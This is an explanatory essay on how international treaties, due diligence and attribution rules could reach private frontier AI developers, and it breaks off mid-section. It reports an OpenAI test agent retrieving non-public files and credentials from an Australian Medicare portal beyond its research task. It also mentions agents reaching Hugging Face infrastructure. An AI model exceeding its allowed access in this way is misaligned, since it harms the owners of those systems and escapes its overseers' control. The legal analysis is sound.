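# Binding private AI developers through treaties between states

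## How a treaty between states reaches a company

Treaties are agreements between states, but private companies train most of the world's most capable AI models. Governments that want international rules for those models therefore have to work out how a promise between governments can change what a company does. The companies and laboratories that train these models are called frontier AI developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

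States faced this difficulty long before AI, and since the 1960s they have used treaties to control privately owned satellites, nuclear reactors, oil tankers, seabed-mining ventures and chemical plants, and to stop companies from bribing foreign officials. These treaties differ a good deal in who has the duty, who monitors the firm, who pays for damage, and what a government can do about a firm that refuses to comply or moves abroad.

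Interest in a treaty on AI grew during 2026, after AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) escaped the limits of their tests. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, in July agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. There was no obvious international rule addressed to OpenAI, an American company, about its software getting into a foreign government's system.

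### What a treaty is and who can be party to one

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on treaties. It entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations treaty database. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

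Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A convention, a protocol or an exchange of letters can each be a treaty if the states meant to take on legal obligations, and a document with a more formal title may create none. A state commonly joins by signing the treaty and then ratifying it, which is the formal act of consent. It becomes a state party when the treaty enters into force for it, and Article 26 then requires it to perform the treaty in good faith.

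Every state can conclude treaties, as can international organisations such as the European Union, but companies cannot. A company is a legal person, meaning that it can hold rights and duties, but it gets that status from the domestic law of some country. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in 1952 on whether a state's agreement with a company could be a treaty. Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession from the Iranian government was also a kind of treaty between Iran and Britain, because the two governments had settled the underlying dispute at the League of Nations. The court held that the concession was only a contract between Iran and the company, and that the diplomacy behind it did not make it a treaty.

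A treaty does not ordinarily bind a company directly, probably because states usually write treaties as promises about their own conduct and leave each government to deal with its own companies. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, but the drafters had states in mind. A company's lack of consent does not by itself explain why treaties don't bind it, since a country's tax code binds companies that never consented to it.

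In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, considered an agreement between Poland and the Free City of Danzig about railway employees. It accepted that states can, if they intend to, adopt treaty rules that create rights and obligations for individuals, which national courts then enforce. Many modern investment treaties give rights to companies by letting a foreign company bring a claim against a state before arbitrators. States have given companies rights under treaties far more readily than duties.

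### From the treaty to the company

The usual path has five links: a duty on the state, a domestic law, a regulator, the company, and a court. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a useful example because it depends on facts that companies will learn first. Suppose the two governments turned it into a treaty in which each promised to warn the other when an AI agent from its territory broke into computers in the other country.

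The duty formally falls on the two governments, but neither runs the agents, so each would rely on a developer to tell it what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

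Such a system normally requires implementing legislation, the domestic law by which a state turns its treaty duty into a duty on people and companies. The legislature has to decide what counts as a reportable incident, who must report it, how quickly, and what the penalty is for failing to do so. These choices determine much of a treaty's practical content, and two parties can turn the same treaty sentence into quite different statutes. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose comparison Biometric Update summarises, found that the US federal process for handling risky models is voluntary, under Executive Order 14409, while California law and the EU's AI Act impose binding duties. To carry out a treaty, the United States would therefore need either new federal law or considerable trust that companies would comply voluntarily. It could not rely on California's law alone, because under Article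 29 of the Vienna Convention a treaty binds a state across its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise.

A regulator then has to apply the law. Triolo expected the incident channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulatory bodies. A government with the authority and the will can act quickly. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. No treaty was involved, but the episode suggests that a host state can stop a frontier developer's product at short notice, and that a crude order can do more than the government intended.

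The last step is the domestic courts, where a regulator can sue a company for failing to report and the company can challenge an order it thinks unlawful. The June directive raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it. International courts are not normally involved in these cases. If a developer hides an incident, it has broken domestic law. Whether its government has also broken the treaty depends on what the government promised and how seriously it tried to enforce the rule. If the legislature never passed the law, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the company may not have broken any law.

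### When a court can apply the treaty itself

In some countries, courts can apply a treaty without a separate statute. Lawyers call a system "monist" if a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state has joined it, and "dualist" if the treaty needs a statute before courts will apply it.

Britain is the standard dualist case. A treaty does not change the law there unless Parliament legislates, because ministers make treaties and could otherwise make law without Parliament. The Netherlands is close to the opposite. Its constitution makes treaty provisions binding on everyone once the government has published them, if their content allows it, and courts must set aside Dutch statutes that conflict with them.

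The United States falls in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished "self-executing" treaties, which courts can apply directly, from treaties that amount to a promise that Congress will act. China's constitution does not settle whether treaties in general apply directly in domestic law. Chinese courts have applied some commercial treaties directly, and other treaties reach companies through legislation.

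Both methods bind airlines. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable when an accident on board kills or injures a passenger on an international flight. American courts apply that rule directly, while British courts apply it because an Act of Parliament, the Carriage by Air Act 1961, gives it the force of law. The airline's liability to the passenger is much the same in both countries.

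A judge can apply the rule with little else because it identifies who is liable, to whom and for what. An AI treaty might instead provide that each party "shall take appropriate measures" to ensure the safe development of AI. No judge could tell from that clause whether a developer had tested its model enough, so even a Dutch court would probably wait for legislation. Punishing a developer is harder still, because criminal courts generally require domestic law to have already set out the offence and the penalty. For AI, then, the difference between monist and dualist states may matter less than how precisely negotiators write the treaty.

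A state remains bound by a treaty even if its domestic law fails to implement it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify its failure to perform a treaty. The rule protects the other parties, who have no say in that state's legislature or courts. Without it, any government could escape a treaty by declining to pass the necessary law. Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can contest its consent to a treaty if its representatives gave that consent in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who may make treaties.

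The death-penalty case of José Medellín shows that a state can have an international obligation that its own courts are not bound to enforce. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform Mexican prisoners, including Medellín, of their right to contact their consulate, and required it to review their convictions and sentences. In 2008 the US Supreme Court accepted that the judgment created an international obligation, but held that, without an act of Congress, it was not domestic law binding on Texas courts. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the international court later found the United States in breach. Under the customary version of Article 27, the United States remained responsible internationally, but this did not prevent the execution. Similarly, a foreign government relying on an AI treaty that had not been implemented in domestic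 law would have a good claim against the state but could not enforce the treaty against the developer.

### Five routes

States have tried five main ways of getting an international rule to a company, and they sometimes combine them.

Governments can promise one another in a treaty to pass a particular kind of law, which companies must then follow like any other law in their own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials both rely on this method. Other parties can fairly easily check whether a government has passed the law, but they will find it much harder to see from abroad whether anybody enforces it.

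International law can also require a state to prevent harm but let it choose the means. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires the state to take reasonable measures against harm by those under its jurisdiction. A state does not breach this duty merely because harm occurs. The Medicare portal breach raised the question of how much this standard requires of a government with AI companies in its territory.

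Due diligence is different from attribution, the legal rules for when an act counts as the act of a state. A government official's conduct counts, and a company's may count if it acted on the government's instructions. A private developer's ordinary business normally does not, so a complaint about it has to concern what the state itself failed to do.

A third approach is to make companies liable for accidents. Under the main nuclear and oil-spill conventions, the plant's operator or the ship's owner must compensate victims, generally without proof of fault, and national courts hear the claims. The company usually has to carry insurance as well. These costs give it a reason to be careful that does not depend on inspections. The incentive is weaker for very large accidents, because a firm cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have, and the prospect of a bill beyond that sum adds little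 to its caution.

Companies can sign political pledges alongside governments, but not treaties. Companies and governments both signed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace of November 2018 and the Christchurch Call of 2019, on terrorist content online. Pledges need no ratification, and a company can join one even if its home government does not. However, a company that breaks its pledge ordinarily faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

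The last possibility is to write the company's duty into the treaty. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) treats this as one of two ways for a binding regime to secure the compliance of private AI laboratories, the other being domestic law. Baker calls direct obligations on corporations the less common approach, and adds that even then states would probably keep the main responsibility for enforcement and for remedying breaches. This is a serious limitation, because unless the parties also set up an international body with powers over firms, the same national regulators and courts would still have to enforce the duty. The main benefit would be that governments have less room to weaken it.

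### Who builds frontier AI, and where

In late 2026 most frontier developers are in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers. A few ambitious companies are based elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron told the assembly in September that France intends to take part in the race. Private money funded most of this development. Baker observed in 2024 that the strongest models came almost exclusively from corporate laboratories, which trained them on privately produced chips, and he expected commercial motives to keep driving the field unless governments invested heavily.

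Because the AI industry is concentrated in the United States and China, a treaty could cover most of it with only those two governments as members, but could fail without them. A treaty creates no duties for states outside it, so an agreement among all the other states would leave Washington and Beijing free to regulate their developers or not. Its members could still set conditions for AI products sold in their own markets, but those conditions would reach only companies that want to sell there.

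Moving abroad may not free an American company from its government either. In November President Donald Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Whether or not he carries out the threat, he is claiming control over where firms put their computers, while rejecting international control of how they use them.

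### Diplomacy at the end of November 2026

The United States has opposed a larger UN role in governing AI all year. In February it forced a recorded vote on the 40 members of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its representative called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). In September Trump told the Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times reported. At the Security Council a day later, the American representative opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation on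 safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, evaluation by qualified outsiders, and exploration of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China signed, as Biometric Update noted. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, and by 23 November 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting negotiations.

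A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general obligations and institutions, then fill in the details through later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most workable form for AI, but they warn that many earlier framework conventions proved ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope and sets specific obligations from the outset on issues where states already agree. Specific obligations matter for companies because general ones give a national legislature almost nothing to enact, so a convention containing only general obligations could go years without noticeably affecting a developer. Singapore's proposal also leaves open whether enforcement would fall to an international body or to national governments.

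Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing alone. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the Chinese wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

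The two parallel announcements look like a political understanding, not a treaty. A modest title would not stop them from being a treaty, but they state no duties, and neither government has presented them as more than an understanding. Another understanding is looser still. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. Under Article 3, an oral agreement can still bind states, though its terms would be hard to prove.

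The talks have since advanced a little. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The next day in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. The tone has changed since September, but so far the talks have produced nothing for a legislature to implement. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

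UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold further discussions within two years but no commitment to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on non-military AI over American and European objections. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to CNews. A Russian diplomat said the draft stresses the need to keep a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The full Assembly will take it up in December, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it would place no duty on companies even if it passed.

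The Assembly also holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, meant to build support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first, in Geneva in July, gave every government an equal seat, and companies contributed through consultations beforehand. Its chairs concluded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, for the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The chairs have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

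## The 2026 Medicare portal breach and a state's duty to control its companies

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not find out until September. No treaty between the United States and Australia deals specifically with AI agents. Any obligation the United States owed Australia would have to come from older, more general rules about private activity that causes harm across a border.

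### What happened between June and November

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the company expected the model to rely on published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in eastern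 Australia.

OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing old test runs because of the Hugging Face incident in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days. Albanese made the matter public on 24 September and said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

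OpenAI's account of what the agent took changed over those weeks. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. Both times, it said it had found no access to patients' records. In the statement, it also named three other bodies whose sites its models had used: the Institute of Health and Welfare and agencies of the New South Wales and Victorian governments. Some of that material appears to have been public already.

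On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. More importantly for the law, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the hearing that they could decide for themselves whether to tell a government about a break-in by their agents, and both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

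The Australian government released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and some legal protection for developers that report. It also recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Albanese promised a new regulator, and legislation is due in 2027.

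OpenAI itself will not face criminal penalties, but whether it broke any Australian law is less settled. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, called this unclear, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

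### The company's act and the government's omission

Australia directed its public complaints at OpenAI, and Albanese raised the matter with Altman personally. Nothing in the published record suggests that the US government asked for the test or knew about it, so on these facts the intrusion was OpenAI's act, not the United States'.

The United States could still be responsible for what it failed to do. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international rules, cover omissions as well as actions. If a state has a duty to prevent some kind of harm and makes no adequate effort, it is responsible for its own lack of effort rather than for the private act. Australia would therefore have to show what the United States should have done before June, or between June and September, and failed to do.

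Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make an adequate effort towards an outcome, rather than an obligation of result, which requires it to achieve the outcome. Harm alone therefore does not breach it. A state is also generally not responsible for failing to prevent harm if no harm occurs, however careless it was. But it can breach separate duties, such as a duty to assess risks or notify a neighbour, without any damage.

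### Four decisions behind the due diligence test

The modern rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter that a private Canadian company operated at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur fumes from the smelter drifted south into the state of Washington and damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration, and in the final award of 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

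The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed a detailed operating regime on the plant, with recording instruments and limits on emissions. This came close to regulating a private firm from abroad, but it depended on Canada's consent. In a 1935 convention, Canada had agreed to pay for earlier damage and to submit the remaining questions to the tribunal. The award is a single arbitration about air pollution, so its authority for other kinds of harm comes mostly from later courts that built on it.

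The International Court of Justice considered how to prove a state's knowledge in *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. The court found that nobody could have laid them without Albania knowing, since it kept a close watch on the strait. It held that Albania should have warned approaching ships, because every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The judges did not presume knowledge from control of territory alone, but because Albania controlled the evidence, they let Britain rely on inference that left no room for reasonable doubt.

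If the duty depended only on actual knowledge, a government could avoid it by not monitoring its companies. *Pulp Mills* (2010) partly closes that gap. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two European companies to build mills on the river between the two countries. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including monitoring of private operators. It found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify through the joint river commission before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved that the working mill had polluted the river in breach of Uruguay's obligations. The court treated its declaration of the failure to notify as a sufficient remedy for it, and the mill stayed open.

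The court's advisory opinion on climate change, delivered unanimously on 23 July 2025, contains the clearest statement about private companies. The judges explained that a state may be responsible even if private emissions are not treated as its own acts. It may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, for example by "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The court applied the customary duty to every state, including those that have left or never joined the climate treaties, and called the standard of diligence stringent. What a state must do depends on the available science, the applicable international standards, the risk and the state's own capabilities.

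An advisory opinion is not binding, though governments and courts treat it as weighty evidence of the law. This one also concerned a harm that the court regarded as grave and scientifically established. An AI agent reading statistical files is a very different case, so the analogy needs more support than the shared phrase "due diligence".

### What the test would mean for the United States

Under these decisions, a court would examine whether the state knew, had the capacity to act, could have foreseen the harm, and took reasonable measures. It would also have to find that the harm was serious enough.

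Australia would have difficulty proving that the US government had the required knowledge. No published account shows that it knew about the breach before Australia did, and OpenAI itself did not know until 12 August. In *Corfu Channel*, the court inferred Albania's knowledge from its watch over the strait. A court could hardly draw the same inference here, because the American government does not routinely watch a company's internal test runs. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia as soon as it knew, but a private company's knowledge is not its government's, and no general American rule required OpenAI to pass the information on.

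The United States clearly has the power to control its AI developers. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the International Court of Justice measured a state's duty to prevent genocide by its capacity to influence effectively those likely to commit it. American law reaches OpenAI, as it reached Anthropic when the June directive led the company to withdraw two models. But being able to stop an activity does not by itself put a state in breach, because the state may not have had reason to stop it.

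The date of the breach matters a good deal to whether the United States could have foreseen it. In June the US government already took AI-enabled hacking seriously, but the concern behind the Anthropic directive was that people might misuse a model. An agent breaking into a foreign government's portal while answering a research question was a less obvious danger. Cyprus Mail described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Since the Hugging Face incident and the September disclosures, no government with frontier developers can plausibly call such an event unforeseeable. If another American agent did the same thing in 2027, Australia would have a considerably stronger case than it has over the June breach.

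American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, which covers human hackers well. But it imposed no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, and the federal bill that would create one had not passed by the October hearing. This looks thin against the vigilance that *Pulp Mills* requires, since a government cannot be vigilant about incidents it never hears of. The United States could answer that states had not agreed on a standard for supervising internal tests, and that Australia had no such reporting rule either. The European Union did require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, so there was at least a precedent. A court would probably hesitate to find that a state acted unreasonably in June 2026 by lacking a rule that most states lacked.

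Australia might also struggle to show enough harm. Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy, and the information the agent took from the Medicare portal has since become public, according to ABC News. Australia could reasonably say that an intrusion into government systems is serious in itself, and that investigating it cost time and money. That argument would likely fail under the Trail Smelter standard of "serious consequence". On the published facts, the United States probably did not breach a duty of due diligence in June, but its continued lack of a reporting rule becomes harder to defend with each further incident.

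The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 fits the facts more closely than any of these cases. The United States and Australia are both parties, and it obliges them to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right. Article 12 also requires parties to make companies liable in some circumstances where a lack of supervision allowed an offence, but only if a human being committed the offence while acting under the company's authority and for its benefit. The article therefore does not apply if no employee intended the intrusion. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would fill part of this gap in Australian law, since liability would depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps and would not require a human hacker. The convention also permits a party to send another party useful information from its investigations without a request, but does not require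 it to do so.

### Does due diligence apply in cyberspace?

The analysis so far assumes that a rule from cases about pollution and naval mines also covers computer networks. States have argued about this for more than a decade. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but listed this as a voluntary, non-binding norm. Some governments see the norm as a cautious restatement of existing law, and others see it as evidence that no such law exists yet.

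*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the most detailed case for a binding rule. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it records their opinions, not the agreement of any government. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to stop such an operation.

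The Tallinn Manual limits the duty to operations that are under way or that somebody has taken concrete steps to launch, and most of its experts rejected any general duty to monitor networks or take preventive measures. This is much weaker than the vigilance required in *Pulp Mills*. The difference is decisive for AI, because under the Tallinn version a government that does not supervise its developers may never learn enough to owe anything. The experts did accept that a state can be at fault if it should have known of a particular operation. Under *Pulp Mills*, the lack of supervision would itself be a failure. An Australian lawyer would need this broader version to make a useful argument about the June 2026 breach.

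The Tallinn rule also depends on territory, not on a company's nationality. If a Californian developer ran an agent in a data centre in a third country, that country would have the clearer duty to stop it, though it might know nothing about the test. The United States would still have power over the company's headquarters and staff, and the duty in the climate opinion extends to activities within a state's jurisdiction or control. States have not settled how to reconcile these two approaches for cloud computing.

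A substantial group of governments accepts that due diligence is a binding duty online. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan have each published positions saying so, and the African Union and the European Union adopted common statements in 2024 that include it. Britain disagreed in 2021, reasoning that because states had described the principle as a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general made a similar argument in 2020, and New Zealand said the same year that it was not yet convinced a cyber-specific obligation had formed. The United States has not endorsed the rule as binding in its main public statements.

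Few governments have publicly blamed another state for breaching cyber due diligence, which supports the sceptics. Their opponents reply that the general rule from *Corfu Channel* applies because it was never limited to a particular technology, and that states should have to show why the internet is an exception. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued in 2021 that asking whether a single cyber-specific rule exists is partly a distraction, because several existing duties to prevent harm already apply online. That seems the better reading of the case law, but the general rule is vague, so a government that doubts the duty can still dispute what it requires.

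Australia's position gives it little help. In its 2017 international cyber strategy, it accepted that sovereignty brings responsibility for what happens on a state's territory. It said a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. By that test, Washington was expected to act only if it knew of the intrusion. There would also be a dispute over whether a private agent's intrusion is an "internationally wrongful act" at all, since such acts are normally those of states.

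Australia would also have trouble finding a court to hear its claim. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, so Australia would need American consent or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute. Without either, a due diligence claim is mainly a diplomatic argument that Australia could use when negotiating an incident-reporting arrangement with the United States.

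### The right to life and precaution

In 2025 some legal scholars went further and argued that states are already obliged to regulate AI, without a new treaty, because human rights law requires them to protect life. Their argument was about AI systems that could kill large numbers of people, not about the loss of government files. If they are right, even states that refuse to join an AI convention would have to regulate AI.

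Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States and Australia have both ratified, protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said in General Comment 36 (2018) that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and entities. The committee said this duty extends to companies based in a state's territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. In a related ruling, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must have laws and administrative rules suited to the dangers of a hazardous activity. The case arose from an explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby.

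The proponents also invoke the precautionary principle. Its best-known form is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the precautionary approach as part of due diligence and listed the regulation of private actors among the measures by which states can protect human rights from climate change. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads, including Altman, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The proponents argue that governments cannot call the danger unforeseeable when the people building the systems have warned of it, and that governments must at least require testing and be able to stop a dangerous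 system.

The duty to protect life from private activity is well established, but whether the harm from AI is foreseeable is more doubtful. When a court finds that a state should have regulated a rubbish tip, engineers can usually describe how the tip might explode. Experts on AI disagree sharply about whether systems could cause mass deaths, how, and how soon. The precautionary principle lowers the proof that a state may demand before it acts, but it still requires a plausible account of the danger. Its standing outside environmental law is also uncertain, and the United States has long denied that it is a rule of customary law at all.

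A case against Australia shows how cautious human rights bodies have been with future risks. Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee that Australia had not protected their low-lying islands from climate change. In 2022 the committee found violations of their rights to private and family life and to their culture, but not of their right to life, in part because the worst effects were still some years away and there was time to adapt. The science behind that complaint was much firmer than current predictions about AI. The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2024, when it held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to put an adequate framework of climate rules in place. That ruling also relied on an extensive scientific consensus.

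The argument is harder to apply to the United States, which hosts most frontier developers. The covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads those words to exclude people abroad. General comments are influential interpretations but do not bind governments. The United States also ratified the covenant on the understanding that its main provisions are not self-executing, so an American court would not order Congress to regulate AI on this ground. The United States and Australia have both accepted a procedure that lets one state complain to the committee about another, but no state has ever used it under the covenant, and it does not end in a binding judgment.

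The duty that remains is modest. A government may not ignore a credible lethal risk that it can see from its companies' AI systems, and once it learns of a specific danger, it must do more than ask for voluntary restraint. The right to life does not specify which models to test, how long a developer has to report an incident, or who should inspect its laboratories. It also would not have covered the Medicare breach, which put nobody's life at risk.

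## When a developer's conduct counts as the state's own

Australia would have had a much simpler complaint about the Medicare portal if OpenAI's agent had been working for the American government. The intrusion would then have been an act of the United States, and it would not have mattered whether the United States had tried hard enough to prevent it. Attribution matters for any AI treaty that limits what states may do, because without it a government could keep its promise while a company it owns, pays or instructs did what the treaty forbids.

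The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the Articles on State Responsibility (International Law Commission, 2001). The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. But international courts treat the main rules on attribution as customary law. A state is in breach only if the conduct attributed to it also violates one of its obligations. If no rule forbids a state to train a very large model, the state is not in breach when a state laboratory trains one.

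### The four rules

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, the police, the armed forces and the governments of provinces or cities. According to the commentaries, this applies even when the organ was doing business or domestic law treats it as a separate legal person. Under Article 7, the state is also responsible for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. In 1929 a French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible for two army officers who took a Frenchman to their barracks and shot him after failing to extort money from him.

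Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. These can be private companies, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. Only the governmental part of their work counts as the state's conduct. A railway company's use of police powers counts, for example, but its ticket sales do not. If a statute allowed an AI developer to decide visa applications, its visa decisions would count, but the training of its next model would not. Nobody would need to prove that the government controlled a particular decision.

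Article 8 covers people or companies that have no official status but act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct in the complaint. General influence over the company does not meet this test.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct by later adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The militants' conduct became Iran's once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. Verbal approval is not normally enough, because the state must identify the conduct and accept it as its own. If an AI agent copied files from a foreign ministry without anybody's instructions, a minister's praise for the agent would not make the intrusion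 a state act. If the minister's government openly claimed the operation and kept running it, the foreign state would have a much better argument that the intrusion was that government's act.

### How much control is enough

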